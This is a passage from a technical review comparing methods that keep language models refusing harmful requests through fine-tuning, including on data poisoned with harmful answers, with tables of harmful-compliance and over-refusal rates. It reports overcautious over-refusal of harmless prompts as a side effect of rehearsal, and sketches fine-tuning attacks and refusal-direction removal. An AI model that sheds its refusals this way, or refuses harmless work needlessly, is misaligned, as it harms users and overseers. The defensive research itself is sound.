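| Method | GSM8K harm | GSM8K score | SST2 harm | SST2 score | Code harm | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
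| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

The three methods that store safety examples kept harmful compliance at or below 1.6% on every task. They use the examples in quite different ways, so on harmless data, having some refusals seems to matter more than how the method uses them. Refresh Learning trains on the text of refusals, without stored logits, and had the lowest rates of all. Alssum and colleagues did not test uniform rehearsal on harmless data, and Refresh Learning is the nearest substitute. Its result suggests that plain rehearsal would also have done well, although Refresh Learning's unlearning step may have contributed to its low rates.

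A-GEM does not strengthen refusals. It only removes the part of each update that conflicts with a few stored ones. That was enough to preserve refusals here, so fine-tuning on harmless data probably weakens refusals of many different requests in similar ways. Otherwise, checking updates against a few stored refusals could not protect the others.

EWC left harmful compliance at 44.8% on mathematics and cut the task score on code by more than half. In *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), it reduced accuracy on film reviews from about 95% to between 9% and 45%, depending on how much of the data was harmful. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. LwF did much better, and its results are the strongest evidence that a model can keep most of its refusals without rehearsing any.

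### Two defences built for fine-tuning services

Lisa, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, also uses safety examples, but in separate phases. The model trains on safety data for $K_1$ steps, then on task data for $K_2$ steps, and repeats the cycle. In each phase there is a penalty for moving away from the weights $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ at the end of the previous phase:

$$L_{\text{phase}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

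By default, $K_1$ is 100 and $K_2$ is 900. Huang and colleagues added the penalty because alternation alone let the model drift towards whichever dataset it was training on. They tested each part alone and both together on film reviews, with 0% to 30% of the data poisoned. Average harmful compliance was 48.3% after plain fine-tuning, 46.1% with alternation alone, 32.5% with the penalty alone and 39.6% with both.

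So most of the benefit came from the penalty rather than the rehearsal. However, the penalty alone reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 87.0%, and adding alternation brought it back to 94.8%. This is probably because alternation keeps resetting the point from which the penalty measures distance, so the model can move further from its aligned state over many cycles. Mixing safety examples into the task data gave 43.3%, better than alternation without the penalty. This is some evidence for shuffling safety examples among the task data instead of training on them in blocks.

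SafeLoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, needs neither safety data nor extra training. For each layer it takes the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, and computes

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. It then compares the LoRA update $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. If their cosine similarity falls below a threshold $\tau$, SafeLoRA uses $C\Delta W$ instead. Multiplying by $C$ favours the directions in which alignment changed the layer most. With many open models, anyone can compute $V$ from the published base and chat versions.

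A weakness of the formula is that reversing the sign of $\Delta W$ leaves the similarity unchanged, so an update that undoes alignment passes the test as easily as one that reinforces it. Still, Hsu and colleagues report good results even on purely harmful data. With the method, a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples scored 1.055 for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The share of layers needing correction differed between models, from about 11% in Llama-2-7B-Chat to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that the method's effect over several tasks depended heavily on the threshold.

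### Results with 10% poisoned data

For the second comparison, Alssum and colleagues used task data in which one tenth of the examples were harmful ones from BeaverTails. They kept DER, A-GEM and LwF from the first comparison and added Lisa, SafeLoRA and uniform rehearsal, which they call SafeInstr. With a 5% safety budget, the training data contained two harmful answers for every refusal.

| Method | GSM8K harm | GSM8K score | SST2 harm | SST2 score | Code harm | Code score |
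|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 20.1 |
| Uniform rehearsal | 5.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 94.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 94.3 | 1.7 | 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 20.6 | 15.0 | 94.6 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 23.0 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 35.5 | 18.3 |

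Uniform rehearsal removed more than nine tenths of the harmful compliance on every task, which is better than the share of refusals in the training data would predict. About a third of the answers to the poisoned and rehearsed requests were refusals, so a model that could not tell the two groups apart would minimize its loss on them by refusing about a third of the time. The model may refuse more often than this because it starts out refusing, and three passes at a low learning rate may be too few to bring the rate down that far. It may also learn to distinguish the two groups by their style.

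DER had lower rates than uniform rehearsal on all three tasks, by 3.5, 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points. Alssum and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and gaps of this size could be partly due to chance. In a different setting, Pham and colleagues repeatedly drew 250 random safety examples, and the variation in their results suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from the stored logits. DER also differs from plain mixing in when the safety examples appear and how much weight they get, and Alssum and colleagues do not specify whether the two methods used the same refusals. A test would have to hold the examples, their weight and their timing constant to isolate the effect of the logits.

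SafeLoRA left harmful compliance at 72.4% on film reviews, almost as high as with plain fine-tuning. This may be partly because SafeLoRA does not distinguish an update from its opposite, and training on harmful answers produces updates directly opposed to alignment. The threshold may also have been unsuitable.

### Why gradient projection weakens

A-GEM's figure rose from 0.9% on clean mathematics data to 16.6% on poisoned data. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to conflicting goals, citing earlier work on gradient projection. A model can usually improve at a task by training on harmless data without becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests, but learning to give harmful answers to those requests means learning not to refuse.

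A-GEM can remove only the part of a harmful update that conflicts with the refusals in the current buffer batch. The rest goes through, including any part that weakens refusals of other kinds of request. With 10% poison and batches of five, about 41% of batches contain at least one harmful example, so small reductions in refusal can accumulate. Rehearsal can repair this damage later by training on refusals again, but A-GEM has no equivalent because its projection only aims to keep the loss on the stored examples from rising.

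Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, trained a base Llama3-8B model on equal numbers of user and safety examples and measured how often the user and safety gradients conflicted, meaning that they pointed in opposing directions. This happened 35.1% of the time with clean data, 36.8% with 10% poison and 46.0% with 50%. The rise at 10% is too small to explain A-GEM's decline by itself. The accumulation of unrepaired damage seems more important, though neither paper tested this.

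### Heavier poisoning

Alssum and colleagues then raised the share of harmful examples in the mathematics data to 20% and 30%. The table gives harmful compliance rates.

| Method | Clean | 10% poison | 20% poison | 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

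At 30% poison the data contained six harmful answers for each stored refusal, and DER still worked. Its loss may be part of the reason. When a model trains on the text of a refusal, the gradient on any one logit is bounded, however far the model has drifted. DER's gradient grows in proportion to the distance between the current logits and the stored ones. The gradient from harmful answers is also bounded, so DER's can eventually grow large enough to balance it.

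LwF adds no refusals to counter the harmful answers, so its only protection comes from imitating the aligned model on the user's own data. Alssum and colleagues explain the collapse by citing research that found imitation becomes difficult when the new training data differ greatly from what the original model learned from. Qi and colleagues also found that even an aligned model tends to continue a harmful answer when its opening words are supplied, so copying the model's internal states may protect mainly against the start of a harmful answer.

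Neither explanation accounts for such a sudden jump. In the two main comparisons, LwF's harmful compliance on clean data is identical to the decimal to its harmful compliance at 10% poison on all three tasks. Separately trained models would rarely match so exactly, so one set of figures may be a reporting error. If the true rates at 10% poison were higher, the increase would be more gradual. LwF's rates at 10% poison with two other models, 12.5% with Mistral-7B and 11.1% with Gemma-2B, are consistent with this possibility.

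Ham and colleagues tested rehearsal with increasing shares of poisoned data. They fine-tuned an aligned Llama3-8B on 1,000 user examples, also based on GSM8K. With uniform rehearsal, harmful compliance was 6.4% at 10% poison, 30.9% at 30% and 53.7% at 50%. At 50% poison, it was 49.2% with Lisa and 71.3% with plain fine-tuning. They did not test DER.

Removing harmful examples before training worked much better. With a filter, uniform rehearsal stayed at about 1% at every level of poison, and even plain fine-tuning stayed below 2%. The test favoured filtering, because Ham and colleagues had trained the filter on BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the poison. Filtering also doesn't address the forgetting that harmless data can cause, but the clean-data results suggest that rehearsal is well suited to that problem.

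### Refusals of harmless requests

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal for four methods in the models trained on 10% poisoned data. The rates are averages over three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (XSTest, OR-Bench-80K and OR-Bench-Hard), with WildGuard as the judge.

| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
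| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

Models trained with DER and Lisa refused many more harmless requests than those trained with LwF. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data made the models more sensitive to anything that resembles harm. The content of the buffer may also contribute, since they describe it as holding harmful requests with refusals, although half of the original alignment data were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

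They did not measure over-refusal for uniform rehearsal, so we don't know whether DER's lower harmful compliance came with more unnecessary refusals. They also give no over-refusal rate for the aligned model before fine-tuning. DER trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs, so it may have preserved an existing tendency to over-refuse. Plain fine-tuning, which made the model comply with almost everything, would have removed that tendency.

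### Other models and smaller buffers

DER's results held up on two other models that Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics. Harmful compliance was 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after plain fine-tuning. Lisa was less consistent. Harmful compliance with Lisa was 19.5% for Mistral and 0.6% for Gemma, but Gemma's task score fell from 30.4% to 21.0%. LwF reduced Mistral's task score from 49.8% to 36.6%.

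They also tested Lisa with the same smaller buffers as DER, again with LLaMA2-7B on mathematics data with 10% poison.

| Safety examples | DER harm | DER score | Lisa harm | Lisa score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5% | 21.8% | 3.1% | 19.4% |
| 150 | 2.4% | 20.4% | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| 250 | 2.3% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

Both methods worked with only 50 examples, against 500 harmful ones. Lisa stores no logits, so stored logits can't be the only way to make a small buffer effective. Repeating the same examples probably matters too, and Lisa also has a distance penalty. This comparison also lacks uniform rehearsal, which repeats the examples less.

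### How far the conclusion reaches

Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER offers the best balance of safety and task performance. Their experiments support this for a fine-tuning service that aligned its own model, because it can draw its buffer from the original alignment data, as they did. The model then only has to keep giving answers it has already learned. Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model do not have those data. They can still compute logits for any public set of harmful requests, but the aligned model's responses to unfamiliar requests may be less reliable. The paper did not test a buffer from another source.

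How well DER works also depends on how safe the model was to begin with. In experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, a Mistral model that complied with 52.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning still complied with 46.7% after training with DER. Rehearsing the text of good refusals does not have this limit, because the refusals can be better than the model's own.

The choice of test requests may make rehearsal look more effective on poisoned data than it is. The poison came from BeaverTails, but none of the three test sets did, so a model that had learned to comply with BeaverTails-style requests and refuse others would do well on these tests. Huang and colleagues took both the poison and the test requests from BeaverTails, and mixing in safety examples helped much less. In their film-review experiment with 10% poison, it lowered harmful compliance from 51.6% to 43.9%. Their model was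 also far less safe to begin with, so the choice of test may explain only part of the difference.

All these test requests are also fixed, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that good results on fixed requests do not establish robustness against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker could search for wording that gets past the rehearsed refusals, force the opening words of a response, or adapt the training data. The poison in these experiments consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, which a filter might catch. Qi and colleagues' "absolutely obedient agent" examples contained nothing harmful for a filter to catch, and Alssum and colleagues did not test their methods against such data.

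## Rehearsal when a model is fine-tuned several times

A company that adapts a model will often adapt it again when new tasks or data arrive, and small losses of safety in each round could add up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how much safety two models lost over three rounds of fine-tuning on harmless data, and whether reusing one safety buffer in every round prevented the loss. They also tested separately two things a buffer can supply, the text of good responses and the original model's output scores, and found that these have very different effects.

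### Three tasks in six orders

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on generating code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own LoRA update, which they merged into the weights before starting the next task. They ran the tasks in all six orders. After each round they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and a judge model labelled the responses. The table shows harmful compliance without any rehearsal. Mistral started at 52.1% and Llama at 5.8%.

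| Order of tasks | Mistral, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
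| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |

Both models ended less safe than they started, whatever the order of the fine-tuning rounds. On average, harmful compliance rose to 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Most of the increase came in the first round, after which the averages were already 64.3% and 23.2%. Later rounds usually raised harmful compliance further, but by less.

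Llama's final rate depended heavily on which task came last. It averaged 47.7% when science questions came last and 22.1% when code did. As the first task, however, science questions raised the rate only to 10.4%, while code raised it to 30.4%. Code lowered the rate when it came last. A task's effect on safety therefore depends on its place in the sequence, and a developer can't predict the result of a sequence by testing each task separately.

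Some of these differences are noise. With 240 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with another random seed, science questions still did the most harm as the last task and code the least, but the gap shrank from 13 points to 8.

They also split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on the parts one after another. Harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so safety can decline even when every round trains on the same task. The single round of code in the table, which had the same total number of updates, raised the rates by 7.1 points for Mistral and 24.6 for Llama. Splitting the training into rounds therefore seems to have made the rise larger for Mistral but not for Llama, although this compares only one run of each kind.

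Bach and colleagues found similar erosion with other models and tasks. They fine-tuned on everyday instructions, mathematics problems, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Harmful compliance started at 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged 36.7% and 44.2% respectively over the four rounds and three random seeds. Elastic Weight Consolidation reduced the average to 17.4% for Qwen but only to 40.2% for Llama.

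### Safety training first or last

Order also matters when one of the tasks is safety training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a safety task and a general question-answering task in both orders. One safety task was BBQ, a set of questions that reveal social bias. Accuracy on BBQ fell by 47 points, to 51%, when models were then trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. In the reverse order, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 17 points. A task on recognizing toxic statements showed a similar asymmetry. Performance on a third safety task, responding well to criticism in a conversation, barely fell in either order. None of these tasks is about refusing harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

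To explain the asymmetry, Ung and colleagues approximated how much the loss on the first task, $L_A$, rises when training on a second task moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$ at the end of the first task, and $\rho(H)$ is its largest eigenvalue. A large $\rho(H)$ means that the loss rises steeply in at least one direction, so even a small weight change can harm performance on the first task. The two safety tasks that models forgot easily had a much larger $\rho(H)$ than the general tasks, but the third safety task did not. Differences in $\rho(H)$ accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting across tasks, though there were only six. The formula also implies that smaller weight changes in the second round cause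 less forgetting, and a lower learning rate in that round did reduce forgetting.

Models also forgot more of their safety training for some demographic groups than for others, and the groups most affected were often the same whichever general task came second. An average safety score would not show these differences.

Putting safety training last avoids the problem, but a provider can't do that if customers keep fine-tuning the model afterwards. Rehearsal adds some safety examples to every later round of fine-tuning.

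### Two ways to use the same buffer

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built a buffer of 500 examples from WildJailbreak and added it to the data for each task, for a mixing ratio of 9.1%. The buffer contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless prompts that looked like harmful ones, with helpful answers. They kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The responses in the buffer came from WildJailbreak, not from the model.

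The training loss had three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{logits}}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the buffer's written responses. $L_{\text{logits}}$ is the logit-matching loss on the same text. Setting each coefficient to 0 or 1 gives four methods:

- Plain fine-tuning uses neither ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$).
- Experience Replay, or ER, trains on the written responses only ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$).
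- Dark Experience Replay, or DER, matches the logits only ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$).
- DER++ does both ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$).

The next table shows results after the final round, averaged over three of the six orders. "Harm" is harmful compliance on HarmBench. The other columns are over-refusal rates on XSTest and on OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of look-alike prompts. All figures are percentages.

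| Method | Mistral harm | Mistral XSTest | Mistral OR-Bench-hard | Llama harm | Llama XSTest | Llama OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| ER | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

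On Mistral, ER almost eliminated harmful compliance, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. DER prevented the damage from fine-tuning but changed little else, so the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, about as many as before any fine-tuning. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Mistral complied with 35.8% of requests originally, 30.3% after DER and none after ER.

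The rehearsal runs used slightly more updates than plain fine-tuning and grouped the examples into batches differently. A control with the same updates and batches but no rehearsal gave 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama, so the extra updates and different batches can't explain the results. The contrast between ER and DER was also the same across three random seeds for one order.

With DER++, final harmful compliance across all six task orders was between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama. Under plain fine-tuning, Mistral's range across orders was 18 points. Rehearsal in every round therefore removed most of the effect of task order as well as the average decline in safety.

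### One signal changes behaviour and the other preserves it

ER and DER behave differently because they use different losses. Suppose the original model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 60% of the time. ER's loss on a written refusal is lowest when that probability is 100%, so ER raises the probability from the first step, whether or not fine-tuning has done any damage. DER's logit-matching loss starts at zero because the model is still identical to the original. It becomes positive only when the model changes, and minimizing it then moves the probability back towards 60%, even if the probability has gone up.

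ER can therefore make a model safer than it originally was, while DER mainly preserves the model's original behavior. With DER, Mistral kept its high rate of harmful compliance. Llama kept its low rate, but also its original tendency to refuse almost three quarters of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard. Plain fine-tuning had removed most of that tendency, along with much of Llama's safety.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's filtering meant that Mistral already refused every harmful request in the buffer. But training on these refusals taught the model to refuse most of the harmful requests it used to answer. Refusal evidently spreads well beyond the rehearsed requests, which fits the earlier findings that a few refusals can protect a whole model. It also spread to harmless requests, despite the 150 examples of helpful answers.

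The weight on the safety examples may have contributed to this. In ordinary mixing, 500 safety examples among 5,000 task examples have a total weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ relative to the task data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead averaged the task loss and the buffer loss separately within each small batch and added the two averages, so a single safety example could count as much as all the task examples in its batch. With batches of four, which they used for a third model, about 32% would contain a safety example, making the effective weight about 0.3. Larger batches would raise it further. Ordinary mixing with the same 500 examples might therefore cause less over-refusal than ER did here, but it might also reduce harmful compliance less.

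DER++ combines the two signals, and its results are a compromise. Compared with ER, it cut Mistral's over-refusal from 28.0% to 17.3% on XSTest, but only from 66.4% to 60.5% on OR-Bench-hard, and harmful compliance rose from 1.0% to 7.1%. This is consistent with logit matching partly restoring the model's original behaviour. On Llama, whose original behaviour was already fairly safe, DER++ more than halved over-refusal on XSTest with almost no increase in harmful compliance.

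Training on written responses lowered Llama's harmful compliance by 37.1 points when used alone, but by only 3.5 points when added to logit matching. Most of this difference is a floor effect, since logit matching alone (DER) had left harmful compliance at only 4.9%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not try other values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which might give a better compromise, because the two losses have different scales and equal coefficients do not give them equal influence.

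A smaller experiment with Gemma-2-9B, using one order of tasks, showed the same contrast. The original model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests and refused 79.0% of OR-Bench-hard prompts. With ER, compliance fell to 1.2% and refusals rose to 91.6%. With DER, compliance stayed at 2.1% and refusals rose to 82.4%.

### Why DER looked better on freshly aligned models

DER left much less harmful compliance in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues than in those by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Alssum and colleagues' Mistral model ended at 7.1% even with poisoned data, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured 46.7% for theirs without any. The two studies used different test requests and judges, but the results probably differed mainly because Alssum and colleagues had aligned their models on WildJailbreak just before fine-tuning, which gave DER safe behaviour to preserve. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado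 started from a released Mistral model that was already unsafe.

Alssum and colleagues also drew their buffer from their alignment data, and this match could have helped DER. The Llama result suggests that the match is not essential. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not align Llama on WildJailbreak themselves, but DER with a WildJailbreak buffer still kept Llama's harmful compliance at 4.9%, slightly below the original 5.8%. Anyone who downloads a reasonably safe model can probably use DER without access to the developer's alignment data.

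The Llama result also makes it more plausible that some of the over-refusal Alssum and colleagues measured after DER was there before fine-tuning.

So a provider should measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in the original model before choosing a method. If both are acceptable, DER can preserve them through several rounds. If the model is too willing to help with harmful requests, written refusals can correct this, but they increase over-refusal. If the model refuses too much, DER will preserve the problem, and a buffer made up mostly of refusals is unlikely to fix it.

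### More look-alike prompts in the buffer

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried a buffer with 250 harmful requests and 250 look-alike prompts. They tested it only on Mistral with DER++, in two of the six orders.

| Last task | Buffer | Harmful compliance | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench-hard over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 70% harmful, 30% look-alike | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Code | 50% harmful, 50% look-alike | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
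| Science | 70% harmful, 30% look-alike | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Science | 50% harmful, 50% look-alike | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

The even split reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 points in one order and 15 in the other, while harmful compliance rose by 5.5 points and about one point, respectively. The trade-off looks much better in the second order, but two runs are too few to show how it depends on the tasks. Mistral still refused about half of OR-Bench-hard with the even split, compared with 13.0% originally. Because the total stayed at 500, the experiment also can't separate the effect of adding helpful answers from that of removing 100 refusals.

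These differences did not show up in scores on the fine-tuning tasks. Mistral's average score for code rose from 9.8 before fine-tuning to between 53.2 and 54.1 with all four methods. A developer who checked only task scores could not tell a Mistral model that refused 4% of OR-Bench-hard from one that refused 66%. Rehearsal also slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks. The average drop from a task's best score to its final score was at most 1.2 points with rehearsal and up to 2.3 without it.

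SafeLoRA, which corrects weight changes after training instead of rehearsing, had a similar drawback on Llama. Harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not make Mistral safer. A stricter threshold reduced Mistral's harmful compliance from 77.5% to 50.4% in one fine-tuning order, close to its rate before fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores for these models, so it is unclear how much the correction reduced task performance, if at all.

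### Keeping the refusal direction does not guarantee safety

Earlier research found that refusal in many models depends heavily on a single direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. To find this direction, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took the average activation at one layer for 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average for 112 harmless ones. If refusals depend on this direction, one might expect a method that preserves it to preserve safety.

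They measured how far the direction turned during fine-tuning using its cosine similarity to the original direction, where 1 means no change. They also removed the direction from the model's activations and counted how many harmful requests the model stopped refusing. The table gives the results after the final round.

| Method | Mistral similarity | Mistral harm | Llama similarity | Llama harm | Llama refusals lost on removal |
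|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

On both models, ER changed the direction slightly more than plain fine-tuning did, yet ER made the model much safer while plain fine-tuning made it less safe. DER and DER++ both kept the direction almost unchanged, but on Mistral their rates of harmful compliance differed by 40 points. A developer therefore can't use similarity to the original direction to identify the safest model.

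*RefusalGuard* draws a more favourable conclusion about preserving refusal structure. Its method penalizes changes to the activations along several refusal-related directions and keeps harmful compliance close to the original model's. The two papers are compatible. Preserving the structure can keep a safe model safe, much as DER does, but it does not improve a model that started out unsafe. A model can also become safer while its refusal direction changes.

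Removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals in the Llama model trained with DER but only 6% in the one trained with ER. The gap recurred with two other random seeds. On Gemma, removal eliminated 59% of refusals after DER and 15% after ER. ER may have taught these models to refuse through some other mechanism, perhaps one involving several directions. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed only one direction, extracted from one layer, and tested only 60 prompts. The refusals could equally depend on a single direction that is easier to find elsewhere in the network.

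### Rehearsing only when a test shows decline

If rehearsal makes a model refuse too much, one response is to use it only when safety has actually fallen. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine this idea with a method that protects weights during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical questions, legal reasoning and code, with 5,000 examples for each. SafeAnchor has four steps:

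1. Before fine-tuning, compute the gradients from 500 safety examples and find the directions in which each layer's LoRA weights affect them most. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation.
2. During fine-tuning, remove most of the task gradient that lies along these directions. An extra loss term also penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.
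3. After each task, test the model on 200 harmful requests. If its score has fallen by more than 5% of the original value, train it for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and current task data.
4. Recalculate the protected directions, because they shift as the model changes, and merge them with the old ones.

For a layer with protected directions $V$, the second step replaces the task gradient $g$ with

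$$\hat g = g - (1-\alpha)\,VV^\top g$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is near 0 in the layers that matter most to safety, where the method removes almost all of the protected part, and larger in other layers. A-GEM intervenes only when a task gradient conflicts with the current batch of safety examples, whereas SafeAnchor protects several directions at every step.

Guo and colleagues compared SafeAnchor with plain fine-tuning and with uniform rehearsal, which mixes 10% safety data into each task. They also extended the sequence to five tasks by adding finance and general science. The table shows their safety score (higher is better) for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

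| Method | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% uniform mixing | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After three tasks, the model had lost 6.2 points with SafeAnchor and 26.6 with uniform mixing. Scores on the fine-tuning tasks averaged 61.4 with SafeAnchor, 60.9 with uniform mixing and 62.7 with plain fine-tuning. The results for Mistral were similar.

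Rehearsal contributed little to this. With protected directions but no extra loss term or rehearsal, the score after three tasks was 82.4. The loss term raised it to 83.7, and triggered rehearsal raised it to 85.2. In five repetitions of the three-task sequence, the test triggered rehearsal after only 3 of 15 tasks, once after legal reasoning and twice after code. Each time, 200 steps of rehearsal brought the score back above the threshold, with an average gain of 2.7 points. Doubling the number of steps added only 0.2 points and slightly reduced task performance.

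The protected directions had already prevented most of the decline, so this does not show that a provider could skip rehearsal in most rounds without other protection. But there is other evidence that later repair can work. In an experiment by Ung and colleagues, a further round of training on a random 5% of the original safety data almost restored performance on the safety tasks and slightly reduced it on the general ones.

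When a test triggers rehearsal, a decline in safety is repaired only if the test detects it. Guo and colleagues drew their 200 test requests from HarmBench, which also supplied the harmful requests for the final evaluation. The test was therefore well suited to the harms they later measured, but it could miss a decline of another kind. They describe the test as measuring a refusal rate, but they calculated its threshold from the overall safety score's starting value of 91.4, so it is unclear which of the two measures triggered rehearsal.

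### What the safety score hides

The overall score is an average of three percentages:

$$\text{Safety} = \frac{R + T + (100 - B)}{3}$$

$R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $T$ is a truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, and $B$ is the bias score on BBQ. Guo and colleagues do not report the three parts separately, so a drop of 26.6 points, as with uniform mixing, could mean that refusals fell by 80 points while truthfulness and bias stayed the same, or that all three got worse by about 27 points. The refusals in the safety data would probably help mainly with the first kind of failure.

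The averages also imply surprisingly large changes in truthfulness and bias. Plain fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal and coding data lowered the average score by 47.8 points, so the three parts together fell by 143. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these points, and probably account for less than 70, because the same model still refused 31.2% of requests in a separate test that added adversarial text to them. So at least 43 points, and probably more than 70, must have come from truthfulness and bias.

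The starting score is hard to explain too. Even with perfect scores for refusal and bias, an average of 91.4 requires at least 74% on TruthfulQA. Bach and colleagues measured scores of about 38% to 50% on it for three newer models after fine-tuning. Differences in scoring could explain some of the gap, but there is no way to check without the separate scores for each benchmark.

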